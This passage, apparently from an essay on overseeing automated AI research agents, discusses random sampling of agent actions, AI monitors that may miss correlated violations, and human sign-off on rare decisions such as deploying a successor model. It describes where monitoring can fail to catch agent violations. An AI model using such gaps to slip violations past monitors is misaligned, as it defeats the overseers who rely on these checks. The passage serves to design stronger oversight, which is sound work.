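People can't review everything that automated researchers do. Ginns and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months. A researcher who spent 5% of the week checking agents at the start of that period would spend 55% by the end if checking grew in proportion. After five more months at the same growth rate, checking that researcher's agents would take about six people working full time.

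Human review grows more slowly if people check only a random sample of actions. If a person checks 300 random actions and finds no serious fault, the rate of such faults is probably below 1%, whether the agents took 10,000 actions or 10 million. But 10 million actions could still include up to 100,000 serious faults at that rate, so the company needs a larger sample if it wants to limit their number. AI monitors can check every action. Two monitors that each miss 10% of violations together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but could still miss 10% if they fail to detect the same violations.

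People can keep up with a few important decisions, such as whether to deploy a successor, change the evaluator, or lift a freeze, because these come up a few times a month rather than thousands of times a day. The research has to wait for each decision, which puts pressure on the person to hurry. A fixed waiting period reduces that pressure.

The remaining risk is that approvers stop thinking and sign whatever the monitors recommend. An auditor can test for this too, by occasionally sending them a proposal with a serious flaw that a careful reader would notice. If they approve three out of ten of these, the company needs to send each approver fewer requests or find different approvers before it lets the next successor through.
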